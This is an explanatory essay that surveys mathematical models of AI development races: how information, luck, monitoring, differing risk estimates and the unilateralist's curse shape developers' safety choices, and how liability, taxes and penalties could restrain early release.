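In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. It uses a contest success function, a formula that turns the rivals' scores into chances of winning. A rival whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. When m is zero, each rival has a 50% chance whatever the scores. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, as in the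 Armstrong model.

Private information is still at least as dangerous as ignorance, but public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches 6, and riskier above that.

Luck makes more difference under public information because the race is then so close. Without luck, the leader uses its whole lead to be safer and finishes with almost the same score as its rival. A little luck turns that certain win into close to an even chance, and cutting safety no longer helps much. If two rivals are exactly level and know it, cutting safety by ε raises a rival's chance of winning by m × ε/4. Balancing this against the added danger gives a safety level of 2/(m × e), where e is enmity. With enmity of 0.9, that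 is 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.37 when m is 6, and both rivals are completely safe once m falls to about 2.2.

Under private information, a strong team doesn't know how far ahead it is, so it cannot judge as exactly how much of its lead to give up for safety. Without luck, the winner in the plotted case finishes about 0.23 ahead on average. A small amount of luck therefore seldom changes who wins and has little effect on how careful the rivals are.

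The plotted case understates how much secrecy can reduce risk. At its settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% without luck, whether information is private or public, so any advantage of secrecy above a decisiveness of 6 must fade again as luck disappears. If μ were 3 instead of 1.44, the risk without luck would be 13% with private information and 27% with public information.

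Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capability is better early in research or in a new field, where effort does not reliably lead to success, and that secrecy is better near the end of a race that a small lead will decide. Companies that can share a market are closer to the conditions that favor openness. But rivals act on how decisive they believe a lead will be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can therefore add to the danger even if it is unfounded.

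### When the loser's safety also matters

In the model so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. In real races, every competitor repeatedly tests and deploys systems, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also let overall safety be a weighted average of the two rivals' safety levels, with weight γ (between 0.5 and 1) on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. The more the loser's safety counts, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the rivals know about each other. The researchers prove this for the case where rivals know no one's capabilities, and use simulations for the case where capabilities are public.

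The risk can be much higher when it depends equally on both rivals' safety rather than only on the winner's. For two rivals that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with enmity of 1, μ of 1.5 and no luck, it rises from 25% to 62.5%, because each chooses a safety level of 0.375 instead of 0.75.

This increase comes entirely from how the rivals behave. Because the model averages the two safety levels, a second source of danger would not raise the risk if both rivals kept to their old safety level. But each rival takes less care, because it now gets only part of the benefit of its own care and still gives up as much speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. When rivals differ in capability there is a second effect, because the loser is usually the weaker and less careful of the two, and its safety level now counts towards the average.

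Frontier AI fits this version better than the one in which only the winner matters, since several companies deploy powerful models at the same time. If their models can cause separate catastrophes, the averaging understates the danger, because the risks would add up.

### Seeing what a rival does

In both models, rivals choose once and cannot react to each other. If they can react, the case for openness is stronger, because a developer that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

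In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the other firm cannot see it. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research does, at half the maximum speed, and the delay is a year. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains half a year of full-speed development before its rival finds out, and the rival cannot close that gap by racing too. Whatever the length of the delay, restraint fails if the danger is low enough and is possible if the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators of frontier models, such as METR, track progress inside companies.

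*Racing to Ruin* is less favourable to openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and fears that the rival may be a type that never stops. Both firms can stop at an agreed time without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because the other firm can respond sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less if it breaks an agreement to stop together and races on until it has proof that the other has stopped.

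In their numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, an unrestrained race lasts one year on average before disaster. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even when a large one would help. This happens only at middling levels of trust. If each firm put the chance above about 12%, there would be no such gap, because stopping first would become worthwhile before faster news ruled out stopping together.

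### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four Cold War cases, sorted by how far behind the laggard was and whether it could see the leader's capability.

| What the laggard could see | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

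In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was far behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

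But American analysts disagreed about the size of the Soviet force. Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports that CIA analysts put it at no more than a dozen missiles, while Air Force analysts said there could be hundreds; the actual number was four. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that people can stress the highest number in a range of estimates for political reasons, so advocates may have used the alarming figures partly to justify missiles they already wanted.

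The timing also makes the mistaken belief a weak explanation for the US buildup. By 1961, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States had about 40 missiles when it learned of its mistake, so nearly all of the growth to 1,000 came afterwards. Some of those missiles may already have been on order, but the belief cannot explain decisions that people made after correcting it. The model is also about neglected safety, not the size of a missile stockpile.

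After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the space race as a case of two close rivals racing because each could see the other's progress. Their evidence shows that the United States hurried, but not that it cut corners on safety, and they concede that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

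The space race is also not independent of the missile race. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), Sputnik went up on the same type of rocket as the missile that the Soviet Union had tested a few weeks earlier, so anyone who saw the satellite learned something about the missile. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the scare partly on the impression made by Soviet progress in missiles and space flight. The same events therefore appear in the table both as a large gap with private information and as a small gap with public information. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* adds that the United States was actually winning both races.

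**South Africa.** From 1971 South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, completing one in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy avoided a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were. It isn't clear which close rival they have in mind, since the hostile powers they name, the United States and the Soviet Union, were far ahead of South Africa. The secret was also incomplete, because the United States was suspicious enough to stop supplying nuclear fuel.

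Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that countries such as Argentina and Brazil hold back because they can see that a race would be futile. But the offer of technology and the risk of international retaliation for starting a weapons programme could each restrain a country, whatever it knew about other countries' arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model includes neither transfers nor penalties. *The IAEA Solution* does model this kind of bargain, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

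They also use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. That fits the prediction that rivals take more risk as a race becomes more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have led it to hurry anyway.

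The cases, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call illustrations, show what the model's situations might look like in practice. They cannot test the model, because the researchers chose them knowing how each had turned out and put one in each cell of the table. With so few cases and so many differences between them, almost any pattern could be given a plausible explanation. A test would need a full list of technology races, a measure of neglected safety that is separate from speed or spending, and someone who did not know the outcomes to classify what each side knew and how far apart the sides were. Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can set the conditions themselves, as they did with the level of risk in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

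### Knowledge of capability, danger and safety methods

The warnings about too much information concern only knowledge of how capable rivals are. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study only this kind of knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh also consider knowledge of what a rival is doing, such as whether it has stopped.

Knowledge of safety methods is different, because a rival can use it to reduce the danger. None of these models includes a developer's choice about whether to share a safety technique. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms can see all safety progress and benefit from it equally, so neither has anything to share. Stafford and colleagues come closer to addressing this choice when they find that safer technology can tempt rivals to deploy more dangerous versions. But that result applies when better methods reach both rivals, and it does not show what happens if one developer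 keeps a method to itself.

Most of the models described so far also leave out uncertainty about the danger itself. A team in the Armstrong model that chooses a safety level of 0.6 knows that its AI has exactly a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and so do its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume in *Racing to Ruin* that both firms know how the risk rises with capability. The main exception is the model by Choi and colleagues, in which an early release shows everyone whether the technology is safe.

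Learning about danger can affect developers differently from learning about a rival's strength. In the two-developer game, raising the loss from 40 to 60 turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both could safely wait. Better information would therefore make restraint possible if the developers believed the loss was 40 when it was really 60, but it could start a race if they had overestimated the loss.

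The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, faced this kind of uncertainty. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and some of his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. They had the same results as everyone else and knew how far the work had got, but they were unsure how much to trust the calculations.

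## Mathematical models of differing risk estimates and risk tolerance

Teller and his colleagues had the same calculations but disagreed about whether to trust them. AI developers can similarly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. They can also agree on the probability but disagree about whether it is low enough to proceed. A developer's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would proceed.

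Developers may disagree about how risky a release is or about how much risk is acceptable. Either disagreement can lead to a release that most developers think premature, because any one of them can release without the others' consent. Better evidence can bring their risk estimates closer together, but it does not determine how much risk they should accept.

Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely even among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about threats to humanity, while Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, have dismissed such concerns as overblown.

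### Honest errors and the unilateralist's curse

Suppose that several developers could each publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers needed to run it. They all want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model such situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The action has a true value, which is the same whoever takes it and is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus its own random error, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

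Let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero in which about two thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1. If the true value is −1, an agent acts by mistake when its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that none of N agents makes this mistake is 0.84 to the power N, so the chance that at least one does is 29% with two agents, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

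The action happens too often because the most optimistic agent decides, and the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth. This is true even though none of the agents is selfish or reckless and their errors average zero. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Good actions are rarely missed. If the true value is +1, the chance that all five agents are pessimistic enough to prevent the action is about 1 in 10,000.

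One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block a joint action. Suppose five developers agree to a pause with a true value of +1, and the pause collapses if any of them leaves. If each judges the pause independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one will sincerely think it harmful and leave.

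These figures assume independent errors. If all the agents made the same error, the chance of a mistaken action would stay at 16% however many agents there were. Real developers' errors are probably partly correlated, since developers read the same research and use similar tests but also know things about their own models that nobody else does.

The errors may also be biased in one direction. The chance of a mistaken action among five agents would rise from 58% to 84% if every estimate were 0.5 too high on average, and fall to 29% if every estimate were 0.5 too low. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats general optimism as a separate problem because it would also mislead a single agent. General pessimism can offset the curse, but the chance of a mistake still grows with the number of agents.

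### Higher bars, shared evidence and deference

An agent that knows about the unilateralist's curse can require a higher estimated value before it acts. How much higher depends on how common good actions are, so Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible actions follow the same bell curve as the errors. Under this assumption, half of any estimate is error on average, so an agent that estimates an action's value at 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27.

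But its decision matters only if nobody else is acting. Suppose there is one other agent, which also acts only above 0.54. If that agent is holding back, it must have seen a lower number, which reduces the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. So 0.54 is the right threshold for two agents. With four agents, three others holding back is stronger evidence against acting, and the right threshold is 1.

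For four agents and a true value of −1, this higher bar cuts the chance of a mistaken action from 50% to 9%. It blocks few good actions, since an action with a true value of +1 still happens 94% of the time. However, the agents need to know roughly how many of them there are, and each has to trust the others to use the same bar. If only one of the four raises its bar, the chance of a mistake falls only to 42%.

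If a safety test gives only a pass or a fail, developers cannot require a higher score before release. The 2013 version of the paper considers a signal that is right 75% of the time. Suppose that five developers each run such a test on the same kind of model, that half of all models are safe, and that releasing a safe model does as much good as releasing an unsafe one does harm. If every developer releases after a pass, there is a 76% chance that at least one releases when the model is unsafe. They would do better if each released after only about 43% of its passes, chosen at random. The chance that at least one releases would then be 43% when the model is unsafe and 86% when it is safe. Companies are unlikely to decide releases at random, but a test that is accurate enough for one or two developers can be too inaccurate for five.

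The following figures compare several rules for five agents, using the same bell curve of errors. The best bar for five is about 1.13.

| Rule | Chance of taking a bad action (value −1) | Chance of taking a good action (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each acts only above the higher bar | 8% | 95% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
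| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any agent can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Sharing evidence works best here because the average of five independent estimates has errors less than half as large as a single estimate. It is also the hardest rule to follow, because the parties may not know who the others are and the information itself may be too dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a long discussion.

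Deference is a less demanding approach, in which an agent keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The agent could follow existing laws and customs, call a vote of everyone able to take the action, or, if the parties can't communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. National laws don't remove it when the effects cross borders, because the country most optimistic about the action is the most likely to allow it.

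### When developers agree on the danger but not on what is acceptable

Suppose five developers agree that releasing today would carry a 16% risk of catastrophe and that safety research halves this risk every six months. The danger is wholly shared, so only the first release matters. The developers will accept risks of up to 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, respectively. All these numbers are illustrative.

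The most tolerant of the five developers releases after 6 months, when the risk is 8%. The median developer would have waited 18 months, until the risk was 2%, and the most cautious would have waited 30 months. The other four developers' caution does not reduce the risk. A sixth developer that accepted a 16% risk would release immediately.

A disagreement about estimates could produce the same dates. Suppose all five accept a 2% risk, but some underestimate the danger and others overestimate it.

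| Risk accepted, if all estimates are correct | Estimate of the risk, if all accept 2% | Planned release | True risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | A quarter of the true figure | 6 months | 8% |
| 4% | Half | 12 months | 4% |
| 2% | Correct | 18 months | 2% |
| 1% | Double | 24 months | 1% |
| 0.5% | Four times | 30 months | 0.5% |

An outsider who saw only the release dates could not tell whether the developers disagreed about the probability or about how much risk to tolerate. Evidence that convinced them all of the true probability would move every release to 18 months in the first case but change nothing in the second. A binding majority vote would delay release to 18 months in both cases, because that is when the third of the five developers becomes willing to release.

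In the tolerance case, all five developers had predicted a 92% chance that the 8% release would go well, so a good outcome is no reason for any of them to accept more risk next time. Even so, if nothing goes wrong, the most tolerant developer may seem to have been right all along, and the others may relax their standards.

### Fear of being overtaken

So far, each developer has followed its own plan. If the developer that accepts a 4% risk expects a rival to release after 6 months, it expects to face the rival's 8% risk whatever it does. Releasing a week before the rival would raise the risk only to about 8.2% and would make the developer first to market. If it would accept a 4% risk for the whole profit, it should accept an extra 0.2 percentage points for about a twentieth of that profit, and being first may well be worth more than that.

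The more tolerant developer can foresee this and plan to release another week earlier. If both keep reasoning this way, one of them releases today at a 16% risk, twice what even the more tolerant one would have accepted without a rival. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by deploying.

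This depends on each developer being confident that the other will release. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer that is right about the technology can likewise release too early because it is wrong about its rivals.

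The size of the first-mover advantage also matters. In the model by Choi and colleagues, suppose that two identical firms would each accept a risk of at most 8% for a single release if they had no rival, and that the actual risk is 10% and fully shared. A firm that waits can test its model perfectly and release it later if it is safe. The later market is worth as much as the early one.

- If the first firm keeps 60% of the later market, both firms wait.
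- If it keeps 70%, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait, and releases if it expects the other to release.
- If it keeps 80%, each firm releases whatever it expects the other to do.

Choi and colleagues describe the 70% case as a race driven by "fear of missing out". A firm risks less by following a rival than by leading, because two firms that release together split the early market and each bears only half of the expected loss. Both would still be better off if both waited. Reassuring each firm that the other will wait could be enough to stop this race, but not the one in the 80% case.

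Sharing evidence about the danger may not slow such a race. Choi and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti in which firms with private information about the same risky project compete to invest in it first. Disclosing that information can make the firms either more or less hasty.

### Unequal liability and optimism

A company's risk tolerance depends on how much it stands to lose and how cautious its managers are. Under Choi and colleagues' cutoff of 1/(1 + L) for a single release, the five tolerances in the illustration would follow from liabilities of 199, 99, 49, 24 and 11.5 times profit. So five companies with equally cautious managers could release two years apart because a catastrophe would cost them different amounts.

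Bankruptcy limits how much a developer can lose, so a start-up with little money may accept more risk than a richer rival, even if a court would order both to pay the same. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping a developer's payment at its sales revenue. In their model, charging developers for harm after it occurs fails even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, because the developer ignores any harm above the cap.

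Optimism weakens liability too. Suppose liability is 19 times profit, to stop releases at any risk above 5%. A company that underestimates the risk by a factor of four will release at any true risk up to 20%. Liability would have to be 79 times profit to restore the 5% limit. No liability would deter a company that thought the risk was zero.

Guerreiro and colleagues study this problem in a model with one developer, which they assume is at least as optimistic as the rest of society. They find that a tax equal to the harm done works if the developer and society have the same beliefs. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller tax bill and releases too readily. Taxing the expected harm in advance could solve this, but the correct tax is higher for more optimistic developers, so developers would pretend to be pessimists.

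In the model, a developer that is unsure about its system can first offer it to a limited number of users, which Guerreiro and colleagues compare to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Such a trial exposes the public to some of the danger. An optimistic developer undercounts that danger, so it also makes the trial larger than would be best for society. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the trial and then use the results to decide on full release. This works without anyone knowing the developer's beliefs, even when liability is capped.

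The remedy proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues, however, relies on the regulator's beliefs. They judge every outcome by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares, so in their model the regulator is never the one who is mistaken. The remedy also requires a release that the developer can reverse. If the developer cannot reverse it, the regulator has to allow or forbid the release based on its first estimate, without learning from a trial.

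### Unequal stakes in the catastrophe

Developers also live in the world that they put at risk. Guerreiro and colleagues represent this by a number χ, which is 0 if the harm does not affect the developer and 1 if the developer suffers as much as one household. With 1,000 households and a χ of 1, the developer takes into account only 1/1,001 of the total harm. A chief executive who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else therefore has some reason for caution, but far less than the total harm would justify.

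Race models often give every competitor the same stake, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out about the Armstrong model. Making disaster worse for one team makes both more careful. In the earlier case, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, μ and e are both 1, and each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a disaster would give one team −0.5 instead of 0, that team chooses a safety level of about 0.67 in the new equilibrium. Its rival chooses about 0.60, although the rival's own payoffs are unchanged. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 37%.

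The rival takes more care because it now wins 56% of the time, so any disaster is more likely to be caused by the rival itself. In the illustration with five release dates, a cautious developer made no difference because it could only wait while another developer released. In the Armstrong model, a cautious developer changes how often a careless rival faces the consequences of its own carelessness.

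That is one reason adding a cautious competitor might help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. But in their model, having more firms also leads to faster development and less safety, so the finding isn't a general argument for founding another AI company.

Patience affects risk tolerance in a similar way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are more likely to restrain themselves if they give more weight to future profits, because a disaster would end those profits. A company that needs revenue this year to survive has less to lose. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if firms counted some of society's losses as their own. Their model assumes that both firms are equally patient, so it does not cover a patient company competing with an impatient one.

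Risk aversion can also depend on how much people value extra wealth. Choi and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Jones in which AI speeds up economic growth but may cause human extinction. Whether society should continue with AI or stop depends crucially on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people who are already well off gain little from becoming richer, growth is a poor reason to risk their lives. Jones treats society as a single decision-maker, and none of these models includes competing developers with different degrees of risk aversion in the same race. The step-by-step reasoning about release dates is therefore only a guess at what such a model would predict.

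### Whether the curse matters in practice

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the curse is often harmless because institutions already deal with overoptimistic people. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the later stages of drug development, which exist to catch such problems. Markets even benefit from founders who overestimate their chances, since most of their failures do little harm to other people and a few of their successes are valuable to everyone.

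Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. His objection is therefore little reassurance about frontier developers. A drug candidate still faces years of trials, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, its own check is usually the last that anyone will make. Armstrong also expects regulators to find it harder to withdraw a popular product that a large technology company has given to many people at once than one from a small company.

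A broader objection is that people who act alone have often been right. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives examples including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and punishment for dissent, and that a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a principle might not have improved history overall.

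They offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting the deference. The 2013 version acknowledges that, in that case, removing the curse without reducing the excessive deference could make things worse. It also suggests that humanity may have been lucky, because thousands of separate decisions to pursue new knowledge could amount to a single large bet on science that happened to turn out well.

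Many of the examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone has the same aims. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's goal, so their disagreement with her did not come from misjudging how much her work would contribute to it. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, the secret study of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Many of the other officials who could have leaked it had taken part in what it revealed.

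The case for acting alone is stronger for an AI company's employees than for the company itself. An employee who wants to warn the public risks losing a job, money and friends, so such warnings are probably too rare. But when a company wants to release a model, its investors and customers encourage it. Pressure to conform does little to stop the company, and may even lead it to release the model because its rivals have released theirs.

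The historical record is also weak evidence about irreversible technology. One commenter argues that the inventor of the machine gun made it arrive only slightly sooner, because somebody else would soon have invented it, whereas some new inventions could end human history. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. But people can only study a history that humanity survived, so a good record cannot show that nobody will take a fatal step alone.

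### When the majority is wrong

Deference works in the model because the errors of different agents partly cancel, which doesn't happen if most agents get their opinions from the same source. A commenter on the forum post imagines a population in which 90% of people follow one guru. Anything the guru approves of then looks like a consensus, although it is one person's view.

With five developers and a true value of −1, a majority vote led to a mistaken action 3% of the time. If three of the five make the same error because they rely on the same faulty safety test, they decide every vote and the rate returns to 16%. If those three also tend to be optimistic, the rate is higher still. The 2013 version of the paper cites research showing that majority votes can tolerate some correlation between voters, so the size of the problem depends on how strong the correlation is.

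Deference can also prolong a shared error if people who must follow the majority stop looking for reasons to disagree with it. The commenter advises people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan. This is probably the best advice, but it is hard to follow in a company, where a team that doubts the consensus needs staff and computing power to test its doubts.

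The choice of voters can also bias the result. A vote among everyone able to take an action leaves out people who could have acquired that ability but thought the action too dangerous. People who refuse to build powerful AI for that reason never become frontier developers, so a vote among developers is likely to favour release even if they all vote honestly. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting everyone affected vote, but outsiders may lack the information they need, and giving it to them can itself be dangerous.

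They also consider excluding any party that intends to go ahead whatever the result of the vote, since it would influence the others without accepting the same limits. Exclusion might encourage that party to accept them. But if the most tolerant of the five developers is excluded, it will still release after 6 months even if the other four vote to wait.

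## Mathematical models of agreed release and investment rules

A vote to delay release has no effect if the most risk-tolerant developer can ignore it, so an effective rule has to give each developer a reason to comply. It also needs a target, which is the release date and safety spending that would be best for everyone. Economists usually find this target by working out what a single planner would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses.

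### What a planner would choose

The planner must decide how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction, running it for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing those years, each worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption for each later year. The gain is larger than the loss, so the planner continues. At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never starts.

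As people grow richer, their lives become worth more relative to extra consumption, so the planner eventually stops running the AI. How soon depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures by how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

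Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and death rates halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When risk aversion is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk because they add years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. The figures in the third column assume that AI brings a very large medical benefit, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is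 worse should accept less risk than the table gives.

Jones's planner must take the gamble now or never. If safety research is still reducing the risk, the planner can do better by waiting. In the earlier illustration, a release today carries a 16% risk, which halves every six months. Suppose that releasing is better than never releasing at any risk below 4.9%. The risk falls to that level after about 10 months, but releasing then would have no net benefit, while waiting another month would remove about a tenth of the remaining risk.

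The planner should wait until the harm avoided by another month's delay is no greater than the benefit lost. Let b be the break-even risk (4.9% here), k the rate at which the risk falls (11.6% a month) and r the share of the benefits lost with each month's delay. The planner should then release when the risk falls to b × r/(r + k). If r is 0.25%, this happens after 44 months, at a risk of 0.1%. If r is 2%, it happens after 27 months, at a risk of 0.7%. Releasing at the break-even risk is therefore best only once research stops reducing the risk.

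A racing developer needs a much stronger reason to wait than developers following a common rule. In Gan's baseline, three labs under a common rule wait another month if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab waits only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. The threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the better odds of winning the prize add the other 7.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds that competitors always deploy earlier than a planner would.

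The planner's investment rule is to move compute from capability to safety until the harm avoided by moving a little more equals the benefit lost through slower progress. Gan's assumptions suggest this shift could be large. If all three labs moved 25% of their compute from capability research to safety research, that would halve their compute for capability research but slow progress by much less than half, so the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to about 22. Safety knowledge would grow 72% faster and for longer, so the labs would have about twice as much by the end of takeoff, when the danger is greatest. A given advance in capability would then be less than a fifth as hazardous.

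These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the returns to safety research. He does not calculate the best split, and neither does *The A.I. Dilemma*, which leaves out safety spending. Jones's figures do suggest how much safety is worth. He cites a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption.

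### Penalties for early release

In the two-developer game with a loss of 40, rushing is better than waiting by 1.44 if the rival waits and by 1.76 if the rival rushes. A penalty above 1.44 on rushing therefore makes joint waiting an equilibrium, and a penalty above 1.76 makes waiting best whatever the rival does. A penalty between the two values turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a penalty of 1.60, a developer waits only if it thinks its rival is at least about 50% likely to wait.

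These penalties are small compared with the 8.56 that a waiting rival loses when a developer rushes. A penalty that only has to change a yes-or-no decision must exceed the developer's gain but need not equal the harm, so a regulator can set it without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be. The regulator does need to know how much an early release is worth. If a developer earned 15 instead of 10 by rushing while its rival waited, the penalty needed to make joint waiting an equilibrium would rise from 1.44 to 6.44.

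Enforcing the rule also requires detecting breaches. If the regulator catches only half of early releases, the two thresholds double to 2.88 and 3.52. Public releases are easy to detect, but a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without telling anyone. The rule also has to define "early", for example as before the model has passed certain tests.

A court or regulator can enforce a penalty if the developer can pay and the legal system still works when payment is due. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential. Ordinary damages are poorly suited to this because nobody can collect them after an extinction. A deposit that the developer forfeits if it releases early would avoid this problem, since the regulator would already hold the money.

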